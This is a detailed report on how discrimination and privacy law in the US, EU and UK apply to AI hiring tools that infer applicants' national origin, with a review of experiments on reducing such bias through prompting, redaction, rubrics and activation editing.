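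| Business necessity | The employer need only show that the practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose | Preferring polished English would nearly always pass |
| Alternative | The applicant must give particular evidence that another practice has less impact and works as well, counting cost | The applicant would need to test a rival version of the tool |

The second limit matters most. Under the EEOC's 2016 guidance, an employer may require fluent English only if the job calls for it. Under the June opinion, requirements are presumed to be job related, and an employer can be liable only for arbitrary ones with no plausible link to the job.

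The weak point in the office's reading is *Griggs* itself, where the Court wrote that a lack of discriminatory intent "does not redeem" procedures that work as built-in barriers. The office replies that the finding of no intent was doubtful, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs and introduced the new test on the day Title VII took effect. That may explain the outcome in 1971, but it doesn't explain why Congress later wrote a rule requiring employers to justify practices that cause a disparate impact. The disagreement is close to decisive for hiring software, because an LLM may mark down Indian English without anyone wanting it to, and a court looking only for hidden intent would find none.

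In September 2026 the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Illinois, replied in the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They call disparate impact a longstanding constitutional tool and argue that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws that Congress passed. They also point out that disparate impact can expose well-disguised intentional discrimination, and the two sides agree on that use of the doctrine.

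According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the opinion binds only the EEOC, and applicants can still bring their own claims, though without the agency's help. Mondaq reports that the EEOC has said it will not start or continue lawsuits that rest on disparate impact. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency rescinded two documents that were nearly 40 years old on June 30, and that former leaders of the agency called the opinion a risk to employers. The EEOC now also proposes to withdraw the 1978 hiring guidelines, which are the source of the four-fifths rule. In Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*, lawyers and scholars say they see the opinion as groundwork for asking the Supreme Court to reconsider *Griggs*.

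### Preferring foreign workers

The EEOC still pursues national-origin discrimination, but it has turned its attention to employers who prefer foreign workers. These are disparate-treatment cases. Their legal basis goes back to at least the 2016 guidance, which already treated the United States as a protected place of origin, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *EEOC Issues New Enforcement Guidance on National Origin Discrimination*. Law and the Workplace (2025) reports that new guidance in late 2025 rejects three excuses for hiring foreign workers over American ones: customers' preferences, lower labour costs, and a belief that people from some countries work harder.

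In February 2025 the EEOC announced that LeoPalace Resort in Guam would pay more than $1.4 million to settle claims that it gave Japanese employees better pay and benefits than others, including Americans. In a private lawsuit, a Los Angeles jury found in October 2024 that Cognizant, an IT services company, had engaged in a pattern of intentional discrimination against workers who were not South Asian or Indian.

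Neither case involved software that inferred origin, but the same principle applies. A staffing company could face the same claim if it used NLI to find likely Indian applicants for a client, or if its recruiters filtered on "Languages: Hindi" for a job that doesn't require Hindi.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in 2023 after employers that use its platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes of his applying. The case is the largest US lawsuit over hiring software. Its claims now cover race, age, disability and sex, but not national origin.

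The claim closest to national origin in the case so far came from another plaintiff, FaithLinh Rowe, who alleged that the software discriminated against her as an Asian American. Judge Rita Lin dismissed it on June 22, 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the reason was procedural, because the earlier complaint had concerned only Black applicants and Rowe had not asked permission to add a new claim. The judge did not decide whether the software treats Asian Americans worse.

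The case matters for national-origin claims mainly because it addresses who can be sued. In July 2024 Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that use it. She reasoned that an artificial distinction between human and software decision-makers "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era", as quoted by Epstein Becker Green. According to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*, she held that employers can't escape liability by handing hiring to a third party. That reasoning would apply equally to a vendor whose product responds to signs of national origin.

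The June 2026 ruling went further under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Applicants outside California can use the state's law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. A vendor is also directly liable for its own part in the hiring process, whether or not its customers are. Lin also let a disability claim proceed, which argues that software can rely on proxies for illness, such as medical leave or gaps that fit a course of treatment. An applicant could make the same argument about Carnatic violin as a proxy for Indian ancestry. But Lin was mostly deciding whether the plaintiff had permission to add these allegations, so the ruling does not establish that proxy claims will succeed.

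Workday denies wrongdoing and told reporters that its technology considers only job qualifications, not protected traits (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). This defense answers a claim of disparate treatment better than one of disparate impact, which doesn't require the software to consider a protected trait.

The plaintiffs have trouble getting evidence. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that on May 29, 2026, a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its bias-testing data. The judge found that attorney-client privilege protects the data because the company's lawyers had curated it. If other courts agree, plaintiffs could also be unable to obtain a vendor's own tests for origin bias.

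In November 2026 Workday asked the court to stop applicants from suing as a group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). In one filing, Workday opposes nationwide classes that it says would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers over six years. In the other, it asks Judge Lin to break up the age claim, which more than 15,000 people have joined since she provisionally approved it as a group action in May 2025. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of these people. It also says the plaintiffs' declarations report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

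That comparison is weak evidence. People who join a lawsuit have mostly been rejected, so their outcomes would look alike whether or not the feature made rejection more likely. Selection rates for all applicants at both kinds of employer would be much more informative. The court will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

### State and city rules

State law matters more as federal enforcement declines. California's rules on automated hiring systems, in force since October 2025, explicitly apply the state's discrimination law to software. They require employers to keep the relevant data for four years and make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence. They also define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one. A language listed by an applicant fits that definition well if it lowers the applicant's score.

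Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on protected groups, and specifically from using zip codes as a proxy for those groups. Barnes & Thornburg's *The State of Employment Law* reports that Illinois extended the ban on discriminatory effects to hiring criteria and methods in general, effective January 1, 2027, and that New Jersey and New York adopted disparate-impact bans in late 2025. According to Mondaq, New Jersey's rules list national origin as a protected trait and explain how disparate-impact analysis applies to online screening of applicants.

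Colorado has loosened its AI rules, though it still has a general ban on disparate impact. In May 2026 it repealed its AI Act before the law took effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the replacement starts on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, and requires transparency and documentation when automated tools materially influence important decisions. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments. Applicants will be more likely to learn that software was involved, but the new law won't require anyone to check in advance whether the software responds to national origin.

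Texas treats discrimination as unlawful only if it is intentional, and its AI law states that a disparate impact alone does not prove intent (National Law Review), so the phrasing tool would probably be legal there under state law. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

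New York City is the only place on this list that requires a bias audit, and the audit doesn't cover national origin. Under Local Law 144, an independent auditor must calculate selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The audit uses the same racial and ethnic categories that large employers use in their federal workforce reports. "Hispanic or Latino" comes closest to an origin. "Asian" includes people with roots in China, India and the Philippines, and the federal definition of "White" has long included people from the Middle East and North Africa, so the audit puts Egyptian and Norwegian applicants in the same group.

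Suppose a tool selects 30 of 100 applicants of Chinese origin, 18 of 100 of Indian origin, and 25 of 100 white applicants. The audit would report selection rates of 24% for Asians and 25% for whites, a ratio of 0.96. But the ratio of the Indian group's rate to the Chinese group's is 0.6. The law also requires employers only to publish the audit's results and doesn't require the tool to reach any particular ratio.

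Mills reports that fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day, but enforcement has been limited. A state comptroller's audit in December 2025 found that the city's enforcement agency had identified one violation among 32 companies. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same group.

### The European Union

The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits discrimination by "racial or ethnic origin", which is narrower than national origin, and excludes differences of treatment based on nationality. The leading case on the difference between ethnic and national origin is *Jyske Finans* (2017). Ismar Huskic, a Danish citizen born in Bosnia and Herzegovina, applied with his partner for a car loan. The lender asked him for extra proof of identity because his driving licence showed a birthplace outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association. It did not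 ask his partner, who was born in Denmark, for extra proof.

The EU's Court of Justice found no direct discrimination. It held that ethnic origin depends on several factors, and that country of birth alone can't justify a presumption that someone belongs to a particular ethnic group. It also found no indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact, because the rule applied to everyone born outside the region and did not put a particular ethnic group at a disadvantage.

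On that reasoning, a tool that used only an inferred birthplace might escape the directive. The directive would probably still cover a tool that reacted to Tamil, Carnatic music and a Hindu festival, because the court has named language, religion and cultural background among the things that make up ethnic origin. It is less clear whether it covers the phrasing tool. If that tool penalises all non-native writers about equally, the employer can cite *Jyske Finans* and argue that no particular ethnic group suffers.

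Germany's Federal Labour Court took a stricter view of language in the same year, holding that a job advertisement asking for "German as a mother tongue" can indirectly discriminate by ethnic origin because it excludes people who learned German later, however well they speak it. An employer can demand very good German if the job needs it. A tool that ranks applicants by how native their German looks comes close to imposing the requirement the court criticised.

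A mistake about someone's origin is less of an obstacle to a discrimination claim in the EU than in American courts that reject claims based on perceived origin. In *CHEZ* (2015), the Court of Justice allowed a Bulgarian shopkeeper to rely on the Race Equality Directive although she was not Roma. The electricity company had hung the meters in her mostly Roma district out of reach, which disadvantaged her along with her neighbours.

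Evidence is hard to get in Europe as well. Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer in Germany, was turned down twice for a software job and wanted to know whom the company had hired. The court ruled in *Meister* (2012) that she had no right to that information, but that national courts could take a flat refusal to disclose it into account as a sign of discrimination.

### The United Kingdom

The Equality Act 2010 covers cases that *Jyske Finans* left open. It defines race to include colour, nationality, and ethnic or national origins, so a British employer that rejected applicants because software inferred that they were born in Bosnia would be discriminating directly. Good motives don't excuse direct race discrimination. Because it includes nationality, British law is broader than Title VII, although employers must still check that the people they hire have the right to work.

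An employer can justify indirect discrimination if the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The employment code of the Equality and Human Rights Commission, Britain's equality regulator, gives the example of a superstore that requires all its staff to have excellent spoken English. The store may be able to justify the rule for staff who serve customers, but would find it harder to justify for stockroom staff.

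Under British law, an applicant could also challenge a ranking tool without proving that it responds to their use of articles, idioms or city names. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), ethnic minority and older civil servants had failed a promotion test more often than others, and no one knew why. The Supreme Court held that they had to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage, but not why it did. To show this for a ranking tool, an applicant would need selection rates by national origin.

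## What privacy law says about inferring an applicant's origin

Privacy law can apply as soon as software creates a label such as "first language: Tamil", even if the applicant gets the job, whereas discrimination law mostly deals with applicants whom an employer treats worse. The European Union and the United Kingdom give special protection to data that reveal ethnic origin, but it is unclear whether this covers a first-language label or a guess that the software never writes down. In the United States, an applicant's rights depend mostly on the state, and a pending lawsuit is about whether a 1970 federal law covers the scores that hiring software produces.

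### Harm without a rejection

Suppose a journalist who fled Iran leaves her birthplace off her resume to keep it private. If an employer's software infers "Iran" from her cover letter and stores the result, hackers could steal it, or a vendor could sell it to other companies. Even if the employer hires her, she no longer controls who knows where she was born.

The label may also be wrong, as when GPT-4o misclassified paraphrased essays as written by Spanish speakers, and people can't correct a label they don't know exists.

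American federal courts do not always treat a false label as an injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers after comparing only their first and last names. The Supreme Court let 1,853 of them claim damages for this because the bureau had sent their reports to businesses, but not the other 6,332, whose labels nobody outside the company had seen. By that reasoning, an applicant probably could not sue in federal court over a wrong origin label that a vendor stored but never sent to anyone. European regulators can act against a stored label even if nobody has seen it.

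### Which labels reveal ethnic origin

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law, and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. Article 9 prohibits processing personal data "revealing racial or ethnic origin" unless one of a few exceptions applies. Lawyers call this special category data, a group that also includes data on health, religion, sexual orientation and a few other subjects.

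In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing data can count as processing special category data if readers can infer sensitive information from it (case C-184/20). Lithuania required the head of a publicly funded environmental organisation to declare his interests, and an ethics commission would have published parts of the declaration online, including his partner's name. A name is not sensitive in itself, but readers could have deduced his sexual orientation from it.

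The argument is stronger for ethnic origin than it was in that case, because Article 9 protects data "revealing" ethnic origin but data "concerning" sexual orientation. "Concerning" suggests a direct link, so the court had to explain why indirect disclosure of sexual orientation counted too.

Two later rulings make it harder to excuse a label as uncertain or mistaken. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the court held that Article 9's prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company meant to obtain it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it treated orders from an online pharmacy as health data even though customers might have been buying for someone else. A Turkish applicant whom software labelled as ethnically Chinese could probably still rely on Article 9.

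However, Article 9 doesn't mention national origin, citizenship or language. In *Jyske Finans* the same court refused to infer ethnic origin from country of birth alone. That case concerned the Race Equality Directive, but a company could cite it in a privacy dispute. No ruling covers first-language labels, so the last column of this table is an estimate based on these cases.

| What the software stores | Does it reveal ethnic origin? |
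|---|---|
| "Ethnicity: Tamil" | Yes, even if the label is wrong |
| "First language: Tamil" | Probably, since most native speakers are ethnically Tamil |
| "First language: Spanish" | Doubtful, since people of many ethnic groups grow up with Spanish |
| "Probable country of birth: India" | Doubtful after *Jyske Finans* |
| "Not a native English speaker" | Probably not, since it points to no particular group |
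| A match score of 62, with no label | Unsettled |

Context could change these answers. The label "First language: Spanish" reveals little about an applicant in Madrid, but combined with a Bolivian birthplace and an Aymara surname, it might help reveal that someone is Indigenous. All the labels are still personal data, so the GDPR's ordinary rules apply to them.

### A guess that nobody writes down

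The last row of the table matters most for LLMs, which can respond to signs of origin without naming an origin. The GDPR applies to processing the resume in any case, because the resume is personal data, but it is unsettled whether the stricter rules of Article 9 also apply.

Read literally, the rulings suggest that a resume can count as data revealing ethnic origin, whatever the company's aim. For example, a reader could infer ethnic origin from a resume that lists Tamil and Carnatic violin. If the software also stores an embedding of the resume, someone might be able to train a classifier to recover the origin from it.

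This reading is too broad, though. Almost every resume contains a name or a school from which a reader could guess ethnicity, so employers would need an Article 9 exception to process almost any application. The ICO avoids this result by looking at purpose. Its guidance doesn't treat every surname associated with an ethnic group as special category data, but applies the stricter rules when an organisation uses surnames to infer ethnicity or to treat people differently because of it. The European court has rejected purpose as a test, at least for Meta's tracking of website visits, so the ICO's approach may not hold in the EU.

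A legal standard based on how the software uses signs of origin would fit the harm better. If a paired test showed that replacing "Tamil" with "Mandarin" changed an applicant's score, the software would be using the information, whether or not it stored a label. No court seems to have adopted this standard, and a company that never ran a paired test wouldn't know whether its software used the information.

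### What an employer needs before it may infer origin

Processing personal data requires a legal ground under Article 6 of the GDPR, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. Special category data also requires an exception under Article 9, and most of those exceptions are poorly suited to hiring.

One exception is explicit consent, but consent must be free, and the European Data Protection Board considers it problematic for employers to rely on the consent of job applicants, who may fear the consequences of refusing. Another exception covers information that people have clearly made public themselves, but a cover letter sent to one employer isn't public. In *Schrems v Meta* (2024), the Court of Justice held that a man who had mentioned his homosexuality at a public event had not thereby allowed a social network to process other data about his sexual orientation.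 By analogy, an applicant whose public profile says she is Tamil has not allowed software to look for further signs of her origin in her letters.

UK law has an exception for monitoring equality of opportunity between ethnic groups, but it excludes processing for decisions about a particular person, so a recruiter could not rely on it to filter a shortlist. A vendor might rely on it to compare selection rates, but would still have to show that the data were adequate for that purpose. The ICO's audits found that vendors generally could not show this for guessed ethnicity.

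Even when a label falls outside Article 9, the GDPR limits the personal data an employer can use to what its purpose requires, and few jobs require the employer to know an applicant's first language. An employer that needs a Polish speaker can ask applicants whether they speak Polish.

### Accuracy, access and correction

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and companies must take reasonable steps to erase or correct errors. When few applicants have the native language a tool is detecting, more than half of its labels for that language can be wrong. An employer that stored those labels as facts would then hold false data about most of the people it labelled. It could instead record "estimated, 55% confidence" and argue that this accurately records an estimate. That argument is weaker if recruiters see the language without the percentage, or if nobody has checked the percentages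 against real applicants.

Applicants have a right to a copy of their personal data and to know where it came from and who received it. That data includes judgments about them. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam script are the candidate's personal data. European regulators' guidelines on profiling extend the right of correction to the scores and profiles that software produces.

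To have the label "Spanish" corrected to "Turkish", an applicant must disclose the origin she had left out of her application, a problem that doesn't arise when she corrects an address. Asking the company to erase the label is usually better, and she can do that if the company had no lawful basis for creating it.

### Decisions without meaningful human review

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Rejecting a job application qualifies, and the GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. A vendor can be responsible as well as an employer. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision where lenders relied heavily on it. A hiring platform's match score could also count as an automated decision.

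Having a recruiter click "reject" may not be enough to avoid the rule. Privacy Track, a company that sells privacy software, advises employers to check how often reviewers depart from the recommendation, and whether they have the time, information and authority to do so. It also says that hiding low-ranked candidates from a recruiter's default view can decide the outcome without any formal rejection. An embedding model that passes only the top 20 resumes to the next stage hides the other candidates in this way.

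The EU allows solely automated decisions with explicit consent, under a specific law, or where they are necessary for a contract. Regulators' guidelines accept that shortlisting from tens of thousands of applications might be necessary for a contract. The applicant must then be able to give her side, contest the result and get a human to intervene. But contractual necessity is not enough if the decision is based on special category data. A large employer's right to automate its shortlist could therefore depend on whether an unlabelled score "reveals" ethnic origin.

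The UK relaxed the general rule in February 2026. Companies may now automate most decisions with significant effects if they provide similar safeguards, but the old restrictions largely remain for decisions based on special category data. The same question has therefore become more important in the UK.

Applicants can also ask how a decision was made. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a woman whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the software had used her data, and that a formula alone was not enough. It suggested that telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. An applicant could similarly ask what her score would have been without the word "Tamil" on her resume, which would amount to a paired test. Companies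 can object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, but a regulator or court then has to weigh that interest against the applicant's.

The joint enforcement action on recruitment planned for 2027 will focus on the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the related right of access, according to the European Data Protection Board's *EDPB adopts statement on review of the Republic of Korea adequacy*, dated November 11, 2026. National authorities will join voluntarily, so an employer's chance of hearing from one depends on the country. Authorities that compare what companies store with what they tell applicants may find inferred ethnicity labels, although these are not on the stated agenda.

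### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies software for filtering job applications or evaluating candidates as high-risk. Software that performs only a minor task, such as converting file formats, can be exempt from this classification unless it profiles people. A tool that infers an applicant's background would therefore remain high-risk.

Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, keep technical documentation, and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Employers must assign competent people to that oversight and tell applicants that such a system is in use. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to December 2, 2027. The regulators' joint action will probably begin before then.

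The Act also lets providers process special category data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic data, would be inadequate, and they must restrict access to the data, not pass them on, and delete them once they have corrected the bias. This eases the difficulty that the ICO's auditors found, since providers now have clear legal permission to collect applicants' ethnicity for testing. The permission is much harder to use to justify guessing ethnicity, because asking volunteers usually gives better data and intrudes less.

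The EU's AI Act bans some systems, including those that categorise people by their biometric data to infer race, religion or certain other traits. That ban, in force since February 2025, doesn't cover ordinary text such as a cover letter, because biometric data come from technical measurement of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or a way of walking. The European Commission makes the same distinction in its guidelines on the Act's separate ban on emotion recognition at work, which it interprets as covering analysis of how someone types but not of the wording of a text.

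A company could therefore break the law by inferring race from an applicant's voice in a recorded interview, but the ban would not cover a program that inferred it from the transcript. The accuracy tests give little reason to treat the two so differently, since programs identified first languages from transcripts 84% of the time. The gap is less serious because the GDPR still applies to the transcript.

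### State privacy laws in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. About twenty states have their own, and several cover inferences or national origin. Colorado's rules require consent for inferences that indicate a person's racial or ethnic origin. Maryland and Oregon list national origin itself as sensitive, and Maryland prohibits companies from selling sensitive data. But these laws exclude people acting as job applicants. They might still cover a profile that a data broker built from someone's public posts before that person applied for a job.

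California is the main exception. Its Consumer Privacy Act has covered job applicants at larger companies since 2023, and its definition of personal information includes inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people who request their data are entitled to the inferences a business has made about them, even if it drew them from public information. The business doesn't have to reveal its algorithm. Applicants can also have inaccurate data corrected, and the law treats information that reveals racial or ethnic origin as sensitive.

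From January 1, 2027, California rules on automated decisions will also require employers to notify applicants before using decision software, and will give applicants a right to information about how it reached its result. The rules apply only to software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An employer can refuse to let applicants opt out if it uses the software solely to assess their ability to do the job, and the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

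### Kistler v. Eightfold AI

In January 2026 Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, two Californians who had applied unsuccessfully for jobs, sued Eightfold AI, whose hiring software is used by large companies such as Microsoft and PayPal. They sued under credit-reporting law, not discrimination law. According to *Kistler et al v. Eightfold AI Inc. Complaint*, Eightfold scores applicants from 0 to 5 and builds profiles from data they never supplied, including social media profiles and location data. It then allegedly keeps an applicant's data to evaluate that person and others for other jobs.

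Under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a "consumer report" includes information on someone's character, reputation or personal characteristics that a reporting agency supplies for use in hiring. If the Act applies to Eightfold, an employer must tell applicants in a separate document that it will obtain a report, and get their permission. Before rejecting anyone because of the report, it must give them a copy and a chance to dispute errors. It must also certify that it won't use the report in violation of equal-opportunity law. The plaintiffs say they received no such notice or copy.

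Eightfold denies that it is a reporting agency. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports its argument that the Act does not cover software that analyses, for an employer's internal use, information people provide. The company also says it does "not scrape social media and the like", according to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*.

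The answer may depend largely on where the information comes from. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sided with the plaintiffs in October 2024, when it issued guidance that the Act often governs third-party scores used in hiring, as Cooley's *CFPB Says FCRA May Govern Background Report Providers and Users* (2024) reports. The complaint quotes the bureau's view that a vendor could qualify if it used data from other employers or public sources to generate scores. The bureau withdrew the guidance in 2025, so the court will have to interpret the statute without it. Under either side's reading, the Act probably would not cover an employer that pasted a cover letter into a chatbot and asked where the writer came from.

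The complaint contains little evidence about whether Eightfold's software infers origin. It quotes the company's privacy policy, which mentions inferences about applicants' characteristics, attitudes and intelligence. But that passage closely follows the California statute's definition of an inference, so it may be there to comply with the law and reveal little about what the software does. The description of the scoring is more informative. One component compares each applicant with hiring managers and with high-performing employees in the same job. If most of those employees came from one country, applicants with similar schools and career paths might score higher without the software inferring their origin.

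If the plaintiffs win, applicants would be able to see a stored origin label and dispute it. A win might help them less with the match score, because the Act exempts "risk scores or predictors" from what an agency must disclose when a consumer asks for her file, and a vendor could argue that a match score is a predictor. The applicant would then depend on the copy of the report that the employer must give her before rejecting her, which could show a score of 2.5 without the reasons for it.

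Eightfold moved the case to federal court in March 2026 and asked for its dismissal in April. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still described it as undecided in October. In federal court, the plaintiffs may have to show a concrete injury under *TransUnion v. Ramirez*. Employers allegedly received these applicants' scores, which helps the plaintiffs show one, but if the court found no such injury, it would have to send the case back to the California court where it began.

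## Tests of ways to keep origin out of the decision

An employer or vendor can try to keep national origin out of a decision by telling the model to ignore it, removing signs of it from the text, altering the model itself, or rebalancing the list that recruiters see. Researchers have tested all of these methods, though mostly on race and gender. Instructing the model was the least reliable. Redaction hid names well but missed most other signs. Editing the model nearly closed race and gender gaps, but no one seems to have tried it on national origin. Employers also rarely know where their applicants come from, so it is hard to check whether a remedy has worked.

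### Telling the model to ignore the signs

In the most detailed test of an instruction, Uluslu and colleagues told three LLMs to disregard names, addresses, institutions, locations and cultural references when identifying a writer's first language. They added a hint to each of 440 TOEFL essays by French, German, Italian and Spanish speakers. Some hints were cultural remarks, like the one about espresso, and others were signatures, such as "Giulia Rossi" above the address of a language school in Milan. The table gives the F1 scores of Llama 3.3 70B, the larger of the two Llama models.

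| Added to the essay | Instruction only | Instruction and redaction | Specialised agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.965 | 0.964 | 0.737 |
| True signature | 1.000 | 0.960 | 0.746 |
| Misleading signature | 0.246 | 0.956 | 0.732 |
| Misleading cultural remark | 0.310 | 0.283 | 0.731 |

A misleading signature cut the score from 0.965 to 0.246 despite the instruction. The model probably followed most of the false hints, since following all of them would have scored 0. It probably was not guessing at random, although that would also score about 0.25.

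For the second column, the team used software to replace the names of people, places and organisations with a marker. This undid nearly all the damage from the false signature, but not the damage from the cultural remark, which contains no names.

The last column shows a test that split the work between agents. Separate agents listed errors in grammar, word choice and idiom, and none was told the purpose of the analysis. A final agent used their reports to name the writer's native language. The score stayed at about 0.73 whatever the team added, much lower than the 0.965 the model reached on unaltered essays. An essay with few errors gives the agents little to report, which may explain part of the loss.

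This test covered language identification, and no model judged an applicant, so it only suggests what might happen in hiring. A model that can't disregard a postscript when told to may also be unable to disregard an applicant's mention of Carnatic violin. The agents are also a poor template for a hiring tool because they look for linguistic traces, which the tool should ignore too.

Instructions against bias have been tested directly in hiring, but for race and gender. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether LLMs would choose to interview applicants, using real IT resumes under different names. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. Without further context, the gaps between groups were small. They grew to as much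 as 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female applicants, when the prompt also gave a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For Mistral Small, the gap between Black and White applicants rose from 2 to 11 points.

An employer who tested a fairness instruction on a simple example could therefore wrongly conclude that it worked. The models' written reasons would not have revealed the mistake, since none of those the team checked mentioned race or gender. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a Japanese experiment, also found that fairness instructions were not enough. The five models it tested favoured women, and removing the name from the prompt eliminated nearly all of that preference.

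### Redacting the signs

Redaction can hide origin completely if the name is the only sign of it. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had LLMs write German resumes from 30 real job-matching profiles, pairing each with 40 names, half German and half Turkish. They then deleted the personal details and all mentions of the name, made job titles gender-neutral, and trained a classifier on the remaining words.

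They measured its performance with AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC for distinguishing German from Turkish names was 0.50 for resumes written by ChatGPT and 0.54 for those by Gemini, and the highest for any model was 0.58. Gender was still easy to recover, with AUCs of 0.90 and 0.92, partly because the LLMs used the neutral word *Fachkraft* (specialist) more often for women.

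Most real resumes are harder to redact than those in the German experiment, where the German and Turkish versions came from the same profiles and had no differences in schooling or career to hide. The experiments in Singapore and Sydney showed that languages and community work reveal an applicant's background even without a name. In the German experiment, ChatGPT sometimes listed Turkish as the mother tongue of an applicant with a Turkish name, although the profile was the same for everyone. A chatbot given an applicant's name may therefore add a sign of origin that the applicant never supplied and that may be false.

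Redaction also removes qualifications. A clinic in Singapore may need a receptionist who can talk to patients in Malay, and deleting the languages line would hide which applicants can. Reducing the weight of words with the p-ratio has the same flaw. The clinic could instead ask every applicant whether they speak Malay and hide all other languages. A "yes" would still hint at origin, but the clinic needs the answer to fill the job.

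Signs of origin in ordinary sentences are a bigger problem because, as Chen and Xiao point out, software can't remove them field by field. An employer would have to cut the whole section on community work and activities, and would lose evidence of leadership or teaching with it.

### Scoring only what the job needs

A rubric, by contrast, keeps only the information on a list of relevant criteria. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026), Isley, Gaebler and Goel tested one on 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy. They treated the admissions officers' scores as the truth, added an artificial advantage for men, and trained models on the altered scores.

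Models that used ordinary text embeddings learned the advantage. When the advantage was set to its largest value, almost no women would have been among the top 20% of applicants. Redacting names, pronouns and other signs of gender helped only partly, because a classifier could still predict gender from the redacted text with an AUC of 0.813, down from 0.996 before redaction.

The team and the admissions staff wrote a rubric of 396 items on subjects such as coursework, grades and work experience, and OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored each application on them. The AUC for predicting gender from these scores was 0.617. Models trained on the scores showed almost no bias, and selected better-qualified and more gender-balanced classes than any other method the team tried.

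One of those methods removed the information about gender from the embeddings. This pushes the groups towards equal selection rates even if one is better qualified, and it selected a weaker class than the rubric did. Another averaged the scores each applicant got as a man and as a woman. It penalised women, because it also cancelled a small preference for them that the admissions scores justified.

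The experiment doesn't show that a rubric would hide national origin. When the team changed applicants' names, they chose new ones from the same country, because home countries featured prominently in the applications. Some rubric items would probably still reveal origin, such as a grade on India's ten-point scale. An LLM also has to read the full application to score each item, so the applicant's origin could affect the scores. And if past recruiters undervalued foreign experience, a model trained on their decisions would give it too little weight.

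For hiring, a rubric handles languages better than blanket redaction because it can include an item for Malay at the clinic and omit it at a company where everyone works in English. But an employer would need time and expertise to write a rubric for each type of job.

### Editing the model's internal representations

As an LLM processes text, it represents each token at each of its layers as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Researchers can often find a direction among these numbers that corresponds to a concept, such as race. Karvonen and Marks changed the activations along such directions instead of changing the prompt or the resume. At each layer, they did the following:

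1. They ran the model on invented decision scenarios and averaged the activations for each group, for example scenarios about Black and White people.
2. They subtracted one average from the other and divided each number by its usual spread. After scaling the result to length 1, they had a direction u.
3. They calculated how far each group's average lies along u, and took the midpoint b.
4. When the model later read a resume, they moved every activation v to the midpoint along that direction:

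v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Suppose one group averages 5 along the direction and the other averages 1, so b, the midpoint, is 3. Activations at 4.6 and 1.2 both move to 3. These two activations no longer differ along this direction, and the model's other information about the applicant stays the same.

The edit cut the race and gender gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually to below 1. It also worked on signs that the team had not used to build it. The models favoured resumes that mentioned an alumni network at a historically Black college over those that mentioned one at a mostly White college, and the edit largely removed that gap. This is encouraging for national origin, because schools are among its most common signs.

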